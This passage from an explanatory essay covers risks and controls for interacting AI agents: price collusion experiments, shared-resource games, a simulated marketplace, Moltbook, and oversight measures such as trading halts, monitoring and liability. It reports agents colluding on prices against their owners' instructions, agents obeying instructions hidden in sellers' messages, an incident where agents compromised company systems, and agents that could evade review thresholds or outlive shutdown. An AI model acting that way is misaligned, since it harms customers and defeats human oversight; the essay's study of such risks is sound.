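Other experiments look more like misalignment. Fish and colleagues point to one by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which the models communicated with each other to collude. Openly fixing prices with a rival is a crime in many countries, and most owners would not want their agent to do it. Lee describes another by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of agents chose how much to produce. Instructions that prohibited collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. An agent that colludes after its owner sincerely told it not to isn't doing what the owner wants.

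### Mixing models from different companies

Two copies of one model may be unusually good at predicting each other. Lee therefore ran markets with four firms, using four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. Some markets used only one model and others used a mixture. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds in each run. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

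| Models running the four firms | Share of possible extra profit | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

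The four GPT firms had the highest prices and earned less than if they had competed. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other firms' prices, so prices followed whichever firm had moved last. The agents were simply incompetent, and their pricing hurt everyone, including the firms' owners. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, where all four firms had happened to start. Each firm made less than half its competitive profit at that price, yet the agents described the arrangement in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

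The Claude firms and the other Gemini firms were better at making money. They started with high prices, cut them for a few dozen rounds, and then almost stopped reacting to rivals. By then, they followed a rival's new price cut with one of their own only about one time in five.

Mixing models didn't reliably restore competition. Gemini and Claude together captured more of the possible profit than either did alone, but Lee tested enough mixtures that the increase could be due to chance. The market with one of each model was far more competitive than the average single-model market. This result is encouraging for people who want many different AI systems to keep one another in check, but it also weakens after correcting for the number of mixtures tested.

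In the mixed markets, the firm that kept prices high rarely gained the most. Gemini firms charged the highest prices throughout, while Claude and DeepSeek firms priced slightly below them and took more of the sales. A regulator that looked for the most profitable firm would often find one that had followed the high prices rather than the one that kept them high.

All four models came from their makers' cheapest range, and Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available. More capable models might avoid GPT's drift and Gemini's frozen prices, but they might also collude more consistently, because collusion is profitable.

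### German petrol stations

The German petrol stations mentioned earlier provide the best field test so far. Stations report every price change to a public database, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could compare stations' margins before and after they appeared to adopt pricing software.

The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, because nobody had a list. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them around the middle of 2017, when the software makers were advertising their products. Stations that adopt might differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so the researchers estimated the effect of adoption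 itself using how widely each station's brand had adopted the software.

Only stations with a local rival raised their margins after adopting the software. If it had just been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without rivals should have gained too. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. The 28% rise that Hammond and colleagues cite for two-station markets comes from an earlier version of the study. In that version, Assad found no change if only one station adopted. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises a later version, in which margins rose by almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where every station adopted, compared with markets where none did.

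A 40% rise in margin raises the price by much less than 40%. If a litre sells for €1.50 and the station keeps 8 cents of that, drivers would pay about 3 cents more.

After both stations adopted the software, they became quicker to match each other's price cuts but no quicker to match increases. This resembles the retaliation in the simulated markets. The fast matching also gives each owner a good reason to keep the software, since cutting prices by hand would win few customers before the rival responded.

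The study can't show what was happening inside the software. Two neighbouring stations might have used the same supplier, whose program could have coordinated them, or two different programs that learned not to compete with each other. Either way, the software seems to have benefited the stations' owners. Clark and Ershov write that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

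In Sweden, by contrast, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) found that margins were somewhat lower on average after stations adopted AI. It used detailed records of which stations used which software between 2021 and 2023. Only a handful used AI, so most of them probably had rivals that didn't, and in Germany a lone adopter didn't raise margins either. The Swedish figures are a reason not to assume that pricing AI always raises prices, but we can learn little from them about what would happen if every station used it.

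### Five fishermen and a lake

Pricing agents harm customers by cooperating with each other. People want agents that share a fishery to cooperate, but early language models were very bad at it.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish the same lake. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses.

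The five agents can catch 10 tons each a month forever, because the 50 tons left double back to 100. If they catch 12 each instead, 40 tons are left, which double to 80. The next month they leave 20, which double to 40. In the third month they want 60 tons but there are only 40, so they catch all the remaining fish. Each agent has then caught 32 tons in total, whereas it would have caught 120 in a year at 10 tons a month.

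GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53% of runs, including those in two similar scenarios about pasture and pollution. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% of runs and the original GPT-4 in only 7%. Most of the others never did, and several exhausted the resource in the first month.

The models mostly failed to work out the consequences of their catches. Even a greedy agent would not have emptied the lake in a month if it had planned ahead. When Piatti and colleagues prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everybody fished as they did, the lake lasted significantly longer. Conversation also cut overfishing by 21%. These are signs of incompetence, which better models should partly fix.

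Piatti and colleagues then let four GPT-4o agents establish a habit of restraint before adding a newcomer that cared only about its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs the others talked the newcomer into moderation, and in others the lake's fish stock collapsed.

A capable group would still have a problem if a newcomer ignored its rules. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and the newcomer catches 20. The lake then recovers to only 80 tons of fish, which can support a total catch of 40. If the newcomer keeps taking 20, the other four must cut their catches to 5 tons each to save the lake. The newcomer then gets four times as much as each of them by ignoring the rules, and a more intelligent newcomer would see this advantage sooner.

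### Whether reasoning makes agents more cooperative

Agents that think longer could be better at foreseeing a collapse, but also at noticing that another agent can make the sacrifice needed to prevent it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two effects in a game with seven agents and 15 rounds.

Each agent received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. If all seven agents used the same pot, each token an agent put in added 1.6 tokens to the group's total but returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to that agent. So each agent did best by giving nothing, even though the group did best if everyone gave everything. Agents could also choose to join a group whose members received another 20 tokens a round, which they could spend on rewarding or punishing one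 another.

Four ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave between 5.4 and 12.6. People gave an average of 18.3 in the experiment on which this one was based.

This doesn't show that reasoning makes models selfish, because the two sets of models differed in other ways too. Within a single reasoning model, o3-mini, raising the reasoning effort increased giving from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But average earnings fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens a round. The high-effort agents would have earned 40 in that group if none of them had given or spent anything. They had a higher ratio of punishments to rewards, and each punishment took three tokens from its target and one from the agent that imposed it, which probably explains much of the loss.

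It is also unclear whether the selfish agents were misaligned. Their instructions gave no goal, so they had to guess what their owners wanted. An agent told to earn as much as possible would have been right to keep its tokens.

Later work hasn't found a simple trend. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation and capable models fail to coordinate even when they would lose nothing by it. It seems safest to treat skill and willingness to cooperate as separate. Skilled agents avoid the mistakes that emptied the lake in a month, but the outcome then depends on what each agent is trying to do.

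*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a newer version of the fishing game, in which five agents discuss rules for the fishery, write them as short computer programs, and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for catching too much or expel it from the group. In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by expelling a member, but they almost never passed one.

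This may be the clearest laboratory case of good individual behaviour leading to a bad collective outcome. Most people would be glad that an AI agent hesitated to vote to sacrifice another. The experimenters found that they could steer the agents' willingness to do so. Increasing it is the obvious fix, but the same people might be uneasy about that.

### Habits that belong to the group

A group can also acquire a preference that none of its members has. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They repeatedly paired language models at random and asked each model to pick a name from a list. Both models gained points if they picked the same name and lost points otherwise. Each model remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

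The whole population soon settled on one name. Over many repetitions, some names won far more often than others, even when individual models, tested alone, chose among them evenly.

A simple invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half the agents say A and half say B. When two agents disagree, the one that said A switches with a probability of 40%, and the one that said B switches with a probability of 60%. A developer who tests an agent alone sees a perfect 50–50 split, because a lone agent never disagrees with anybody. But if x is the share of agents saying A, each round of random pairing changes it by

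0.6x(1 − x) − 0.4x(1 − x) = 0.2x(1 − x).

The share of agents saying A rises from 50% to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. The bias is in how the agents react to one another, so no test of a single agent's first choice could reveal it.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival name. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the rest of the population abandoned its old convention. The number needed depended on the model and on which convention was already in place.

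The invented example has the same feature. If a committed minority always says B and everyone else starts out saying A, the share saying A settles at 1 − 3c, where c is the minority's share of the population. A minority of 10% brings A down to 70%, and it takes a minority of one third to eliminate A. Going from B to A is much easier because agents that say B give way more often, so even a tiny group that always says A will eventually convert everyone.

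A regulator or a standards body might use this to move a whole market to a safer habit by converting a small part of it, but someone with worse intentions could do the same. The ordinary agents in the experiment showed no disloyalty or stupidity, since they had good reason to agree with their neighbours. For most conventions, such as the date format on an invoice, it hardly matters which one agents adopt, but it would matter if they came to treat a short human-written offer as a sign of an unreliable supplier.

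But picking names is a very small part of commerce. Real agents have owners and instructions, and there is money at stake. Any of these might influence their behavior more than a convention does.

### A marketplace where the first offer wins

In 2025, Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulation closer to an ordinary market. Customers' agents look for a restaurant or a builder, exchange messages with businesses' agents, and pay for what they choose. The main experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

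The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but they did much worse under realistic conditions. They also tended to accept the first offer, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous to a business as offering better quality. Some models trusted false credentials or followed instructions hidden in a seller's messages, while others mostly resisted.

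The customers' agents were bad at shopping. A better agent would wait a few seconds and compare offers. But while bad agents are in use, they change the incentives of the businesses selling to them, even if those businesses have excellent agents.

Suppose two oat suppliers compete for the snack maker's orders. One has an employee check each offer, which takes five minutes, and the other sends its offers immediately. If the snack maker's agent accepts whichever offer comes first, the careful supplier loses nearly every order. The most doubtful assumption in the two-firm game was that dropping human review would win business from a careful rival. In this simulated market, that assumption would be true because of a flaw in the buyer's AI.

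This may not stay true. A company that sells shopping agents has good reason to fix a flaw that makes its customers overpay, and this flaw is easy to measure. Fixing it would remove the reward for being first by a few minutes, but not the reward for being a day faster when the buyer urgently needs oats.

### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

The examples so far took place in a laboratory or depended on software whose workings were hidden. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, seemed to offer a public view of agents outside the laboratory. Only AI agents were supposed to post there, while people watched. Within days the agents appeared to have founded a religion, complained about their owners and discussed how to talk without humans listening, and screenshots of the posts spread quickly.

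Many of the posts were less spontaneous than they looked. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. It also found that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate those that agents made on their own from those that people prompted. Agents built with the most common software checked the site at regular intervals, so an agent left alone tended to post on a steady rhythm. A person telling the agent to post would disrupt that rhythm. Li traced the episodes that had attracted the most attention and found that none had clearly begun with an agent acting on its own.

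The timing of posts is an imperfect guide to whether a person directed them. Irregular posting suggests that somebody intervened but doesn't show what they asked for, and an owner can tell an agent to play a rebel, then leave it to post on schedule for weeks. Still, the most alarming behaviour on Moltbook is poor evidence that groups of agents develop goals of their own, because much of it was probably agents doing what people had asked, for an audience that enjoyed it.

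Researchers with access to every post on the site struggled to tell whether agents or people had started what happened there, so an investigator will struggle at least as much with a market in which companies keep the instructions they give their agents private.

### From small games to an economy

The pricing results are the most likely to carry over to real markets, because the findings from the simulations and the German stations are similar. This is especially so where a few firms sell similar products and can see one another's prices. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added competitors, though it remained substantial with three or four. Keeping prices high should be harder in a market with fifty oat suppliers. The simulations also leave out new firms, which high prices would attract, and large buyers, which could negotiate or go elsewhere.

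The fishing results carry over less well because the models are old and real fisheries have quotas, boundaries and people who can be jailed for breaking the rules. People also deplete fisheries. Canada closed its Newfoundland cod fishery in 1992 after decades of overfishing had nearly wiped out the cod. An AI agent that restrained itself in 53% of runs might have done better than some human fleets, so it is fairer to compare AI agents with people managing the same resource than with a perfect standard.

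The experiments measured prices, fish and points rather than loss of control directly, and in all of them a person could have ended the trouble by switching the agents off. But the person who can do that may not want to, as with the petrol stations. A station owner sees healthy margins and no reason to step in. The drivers who pay for those margins can't switch the software off, and they can't easily tell whether a high price is due to the software or the cost of oil. Slow loss of control would need this pattern to spread from petrol to many parts of the economy, and to harms much more serious than 3 cents a litre.

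It would also need the pattern to persist as agents improve. Present evidence suggests that better AI should fix many of the problems on the lake, in the drifting GPT market and among Microsoft's hasty shoppers. It should do little about the petrol stations, where the software did what the owners wanted. People who think that aligning each system would be enough can fairly reply that drivers lost only 3 cents and kept their influence over the state, but they can't blame the loss on agents disobeying their owners.

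Hammond and colleagues recommend that companies test agents in groups before releasing them. This would catch problems like the frozen prices, which appeared within a few rounds, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Four models can fill four places in a market in 35 ways, and Lee tested 11 of them. Ten models can fill ten places in 92,378 ways. Different instructions add more cases to test, since a change of wording was enough to move prices in the experiments by Fish and colleagues. Most groups of agents will therefore interact for the first time in a real market, so people need to monitor them there.

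## Which rules would let people steer or stop interacting AI systems?

Monitoring a market full of AI agents helps only if somebody can act when something goes wrong. The best-documented successful intervention came during the US flash crash of 6 May 2010, when a five-second pause in trading helped end the fall in prices.

### Five seconds in the flash crash

At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which says the company's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the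 price.

Volume was a poor guide because it doesn't measure how many people want to buy. If fast-trading firms buy 1,000 contracts in a minute and keep them, the program sells 90 in the next minute. If the firms instead pass those contracts among themselves nine more times, the volume is 10,000 and the program sells 900, although no new buyers have arrived.

Something like this happened just before the pause. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41, and another 1.7% in the last 15 seconds before the pause. By then, buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

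At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling for several more minutes, so the recovery wasn't caused by an end to its selling.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' programs responded to prices during the crash in the same way as on the three days before. Together, these traders and the slower market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

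### What made the pause work

All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, so one piece of software could stop it. Trading paused automatically if waiting orders were about to move the price by more than a preset limit of 6 index points, a little over half a percent. The market could also pause safely. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until the exchange reopened with an auction, as it did every morning. In testimony soon after the crash, the CFTC explained that such a pause lets new orders arrive and restore the balance between buyers and sellers.

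Individual shares had no such protection. They traded on many exchanges with different rules, and some kept falling while E-minis recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, and being able to do so is another advantage of financial markets. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a share on every US exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

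Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, a later version of the rule stopped trading nearly 1,300 times. Some funds became hard to price because trading had stopped in shares they held. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index moved 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. Many people thought investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that night, after four days in force.

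A joint advisory committee concluded that the five-second trading pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

The granola chain, in which firms' agents bid up the price of oats and freight, lacks most of what made the 2010 pause work. The agents deal directly with one another, so there is no exchange to close. There is no obvious trigger for a pause, since oat prices also rise after a bad harvest. A safe stopped state is easier to imagine, in which the agents could send, revise and withdraw offers but sign nothing until a person restarted them. That would be fine for next month's oats but dangerous for agents that balance an electricity grid, which has to match supply and demand every second.

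### Who can stop the agents

The Australian government commissioned Gradient Institute, a research organisation, to study this problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the resulting study, sorts the available controls by whether one organisation, several or none sets common rules for the agents. The examples in the table apply these categories to the snack maker.

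| Who sets common rules | Example | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The snack maker's own purchasing, stock and payment agents | The snack maker can stop all of them |
| Several organisations together, or a platform they all use | Buyers' and suppliers' agents on one marketplace | Each company can stop its own agents, and the marketplace can pause trading |
| Nobody | Agents that meet on the open internet | Each company can stop only its own agents |

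Even in the first row, stopping an agent is hard because it can create other agents and give them tasks, and these may keep running after somebody shuts it down. Reid and colleagues recommend passing every shutdown order on to the agents down the chain, and giving agents a time limit so that forgotten ones eventually stop by themselves.

A company can also belong in a lower row of the table than it thinks. If it builds a service agent for human customers and those customers start sending their own agents, the company no longer controls the whole system.

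A government could, for instance, require agents to make large purchases on a marketplace that can pause trading. Whoever runs the marketplace would gain a lot of power, which is the usual objection to central control. Shared rules can work across borders. Reid and colleagues point out that flights from Sydney to Singapore are routine, even though they involve two regulators and two air traffic control systems.

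The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have also written a memo that calls for people to identify agents, evaluate them together, monitor them, report incidents, and create incentives for good behaviour (announced in the foundation's *New Memo*, 2026). The memo grew out of a workshop of 40 experts, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*.

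### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier, like a number plate, links an agent to a person or company responsible for what it does. Reid and colleagues also want each company to sign the records of its own agents' actions, so that investigators can combine the records and check whether anyone has altered them. A company can't easily disown a false record it has signed, although a signature doesn't prove that the recorded action took place.

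Payment companies have started to build identifiers for AI agents. Since January 2026, some Australian cardholders have been able to let an AI agent shop for them through Mastercard's Agent Pay. The shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. This shows that identifiers are practical where a few companies already control the network.

The flash crash shows that even when every trader has an identifier, investigators can need years to find out what one of them did. Kirilenko and colleagues had records that linked every E-mini trade to an account. The official findings came out on 30 September, nearly five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. US prosecutors didn't charge Navinder Sarao until 2015, when they accused him of placing fake orders that had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty, though economists still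 disagree about how much he contributed.

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* recommends registries of models and unique identifiers, and suggests learning from maritime law. Shipping offers an encouraging precedent for identifiers, because a large merchant ship keeps the same identification number for the life of its hull, even if the owner, name and flag all change. But owners can choose where to register, and more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage is registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, where few of those owners are based. A country with a lax register of AI agents could attract business in the same way.

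An AI agent has no physical body to identify it. Its owner can copy it a thousand times, delete it after an hour, or rename it when its old name gets a bad reputation. If one supplier registers 50 agents as separate businesses, a buyer may think that 50 suppliers are competing for an order. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. A registry can make such attacks harder by checking who owns each agent and charging for each registration, but both measures would also raise costs for small firms.

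### Testing agents in groups

The Cooperative AI Foundation also argues, in *Cooperative AI and Governance*, that developers should test several interacting agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents that can do very little, then adding more agents and powers as the testers gain confidence. Testers should also deliberately cause faults, such as delayed replies or corrupted messages, to see whether the group recovers.

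Group tests can find problems that no test of a single agent would reveal. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange an order for a quantity of 18, with the delivery date 03-07-2026. Both agents fill in the form correctly, but the buyer wants 18 bags of coffee on 7 March and the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. In an experiment they cite, adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a debate among AI agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

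But simulated tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose testers run a simulated market 3,000 times and nothing goes wrong. They can then be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 runs, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. A real economy with a million interactions like the simulated one each day could still have nearly 1,000 failures a day. The agents also adapt to one another, and their owners update them, so a month later they may no longer match the group that passed the test.

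Companies would have to test their agents alongside those of competitors, who may not want to reveal how their agents negotiate. A marketplace can require such testing as a condition of entry. On the open internet, a company can only build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, and these may not be realistic. Group testing is most useful for catching common failures before they do damage, and developers should keep monitoring their agents after they pass.

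### Monitoring with automatic containment

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. A limit that cut the software off after, say, $5 million in unexpected trades would have done more good than another warning email.

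Reid and colleagues recommend limits on how fast individual agents act and how much they spend. Where companies share a marketplace, its operator could also look for patterns across all of them, such as prices that rise together or thousands of shopping agents that switch supplier in the same minute. The operator could then slow trading, and pause it only if that failed. Another option is a delay in every transaction, which would give people time to respond and stop agents from reacting to one another within seconds.

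Automatic containment needs an accurate detector, because serious failures are rare. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 small markets, 10 of which are failing on a given day. The detector catches 90% of the failing markets and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of alarms are real. If every alarm closed a market, traders would soon demand that the operator switch the detector off. This is a good reason to slow trading before stopping it, since a false alarm then does much less harm.

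People also disagree about whether agents' owners should know the trigger. Reid and colleagues think owners shouldn't know the thresholds for pausing the use of a shared resource, because agents would learn to stay just below them. China's experience in 2016 also suggests that a published threshold can start a rush. But a secret trigger makes it easier for the operator to favour some owners over others, and businesses can't plan for a halt they can't predict. One compromise would be to publish the rule but not the exact number, which an independent auditor could see.

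Monitoring interacting AI systems requires data from many companies, some of them rivals. In a 2025 trial run by Swift, the international bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Sharing prices is riskier. Germany's public database of petrol prices let researchers spot the effects of pricing software, but it also let stations see and match a rival's price cut within minutes. Companies could avoid this by sending their data to a supervisor instead of to one another.

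Some failures are too spread out for any one company to notice. If a flaw causes one strange order a year at each of 500 firms, each firm sees a single oddity and probably forgets it. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026), a United Nations brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel reached this conclusion after a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company.

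AI companies have little reason to publish their mistakes, so existing databases mostly contain failures that had already become public. In aviation, American pilots have been able to report their own errors to NASA in confidence since 1976, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA has received well over a million reports. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement, but they may have less incentive to report than pilots, who risk their lives and not just money if nobody learns from a near miss.

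### Liability and insurance

Liability rules decide who pays for harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings list them among the possible incentives for good behaviour, along with insurance and standards for what governments buy. In principle, if firms had to pay enough for the harm they caused, liability would work like the fine in the two-firm game and make each firm keep human review.

Liability rules are harder to design when several firms contribute to the same harm. Suppose ten firms' agents form a chain, and each firm that drops review saves 1 but adds 3 to the expected harm to people outside the chain. If a court splits the total harm equally, a firm that drops review pays only 0.3 more and saves 1, so all ten drop it. Each then saves 1 but pays 3, so the equal split, though it sounds fair, creates another coordination failure.

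If the court instead charges each firm for the harm it added, a firm that drops review is charged 3 and saves 1, so every firm keeps review. But the court then has to know how much harm each firm added, so liability depends on identifiers and logs. Even perfect records won't always settle how much each firm added. If two agents are harmless separately but cause a loss of $100,000 together, each added the whole $100,000.

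The law also has to recognise the harm as a wrong. Courts in the United States and Europe can punish competitors who agree to fix prices, but firms that merely watch one another and keep prices high have usually broken no law. The drivers who paid more after German petrol stations adopted pricing software might therefore have nobody to sue, even if they knew how the software worked.

Insurers can make firms more careful without waiting for a court ruling. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when one exploded. An insurer of AI agents could likewise require spending limits and an off switch that works, and charge more for agents without them.

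Insurance works best when losses are independent. Take an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay out $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same model and one flaw can cause every loss, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. Insurers already worry about losses that hit many clients at once in computer security. In 2023 Lloyd's of London began requiring its standalone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. Liability and insurance are therefore promising for a single company's mistakes but much weaker for the failures of a whole market.

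### Required check-ins

If the law requires every firm to have its AI systems check in with people, no firm loses business to a rival by keeping these check-ins. It is hard to ensure that people actually review the systems' work each time.

People can review only a limited number of decisions. If a careful review takes five minutes, one employee can do 96 in an eight-hour day. If a company's agents place 2,000 orders a day, it needs 21 reviewers or has to choose which orders to review. Reid and colleagues suggest letting software handle small, reversible decisions and sending people the large, unusual or irreversible ones. They also want companies to cap each reviewer's workload and make the agents wait when the queue is full. Making the agents wait matters most, because otherwise reviewers have to speed up whenever the agents do.

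People can get around a threshold by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so criminals make several deposits of $9,000, and Congress made splitting deposits to avoid the report a crime in itself. An AI agent told to buy oats quickly might also split a $50,000 order into six, even if nobody intended it to. A better rule would apply the threshold to the agent's total spending with related suppliers over a week.

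Approval can also go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company can't cancel the deal on its own, because the seller may already have shipped the goods. Checking the agent's authority again just before the purchase would have prevented this, as would a cooling-off period before the deal became final.

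Cooling-off periods have an advantage over approval in advance because people don't have to examine every deal and can concentrate on the few that look wrong afterwards. They are less useful when the buyer needs the goods today, and they don't help a manager who sees only an agent's summary. Check-ins are probably the easiest of these rules to write and to obey without achieving anything.

### Taxes on AI use

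The other proposals would help people stop agents or catch their mistakes, while a tax on AI is meant to protect citizens' more basic ability to influence their government. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, governments could lose interest in citizens whose work no longer funds the state.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that researchers study a "token tax". Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token. If a customer used $1 worth of tokens, a 10% tax would require the AI company to pay 10 cents to the government of the country where the customer used them.

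Most government revenue comes from people's work and spending, so automation could shrink it. Irwin and colleagues use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the economy:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to tax. With an invented value of 0.5 for ε, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, and it falls below 10% when capital gets 90%. No government would want to tax at the maximum, but the fall shows why a government might look for another source of money.

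To collect the tax, governments would need an accurate count of tokens. An AI company could under-report them, and outsiders can't see the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that rent out computing power to count the tokens. If the count looked wrong, the tax office would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods still depend on solving open problems, so for now every audit would require inspecting the model. A company that ran a free model on its own computers could avoid the tax entirely.

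Instead of tokens, governments could tax computing, which is easier to measure. But if engineers halved the computing needed to write a web page, the tax on that page would halve too, even though the page would replace just as much human work. Either tax also poses a diplomatic problem, because the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed the digital services of its technology companies. Irwin and colleagues therefore think that a group of countries would have to act together.

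The exemptions matter more for human control. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers' use of AI, not to AI that businesses use to make or sell something else. The snack maker's purchasing agent would therefore be exempt, like nearly every other agent in the granola chain. The tax wouldn't slow these agents' dealings or make it cheaper to keep a human buyer.

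The tax also seems unlikely to give citizens leverage. A worker who earns $100 and pays $25 in tax brings the treasury $25. If she instead has no job, gets $100 from the government and spends $40 of it on AI services taxed at 10%, the treasury gets back less than $4. Supporting her then costs it more than $96. The government can afford to pay her, but it has no financial reason to. This is the position of citizens in an oil state, which Irwin and colleagues want to prevent.

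They answer that governments should pass the tax early, while governments still need voters. An early law can help, but a later government can change it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. A token tax is worth studying because it could pay for schools and pensions through a difficult period, but it would protect citizens only while they had some other power over the people who spend the money.

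### When a halt costs too much to use

All of these controls could be adopted and still fail, because people may come to depend on the agents too heavily to dare stop them, as in Andrew Critch's "production web" scenario.

The monitoring example shows how this could happen gradually. About 8% of alarms were real, so if a halt prevents $50 million of harm when the alarm is real, halting prevents about $4 million of harm per alarm on average. While companies still have staff who can do the agents' work, a halt might cost $1 million, and the operator should halt the agents when an alarm sounds. If those staff have gone ten years later and a halt costs $20 million, the operator should ignore the same alarm.

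But dependence also makes failures worse. If the harm has also grown, to $500 million, a halt is worth about $40 million and the operator should use it. Greater dependence therefore doesn't always make stopping irrational. Officials are still likely to stop systems too rarely, even when a halt would be worthwhile. The cost of a halt is certain and immediate, and the official who ordered it will be blamed. The harm it prevents is uncertain, and nobody will see that harm if the halt works.

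The best argument for setting a trigger in advance is that no official has to decide whether a pause is worth the disruption, as none had to when trading in E-mini futures paused in 2010. But a government can still remove a trigger it finds too disruptive, as China did.

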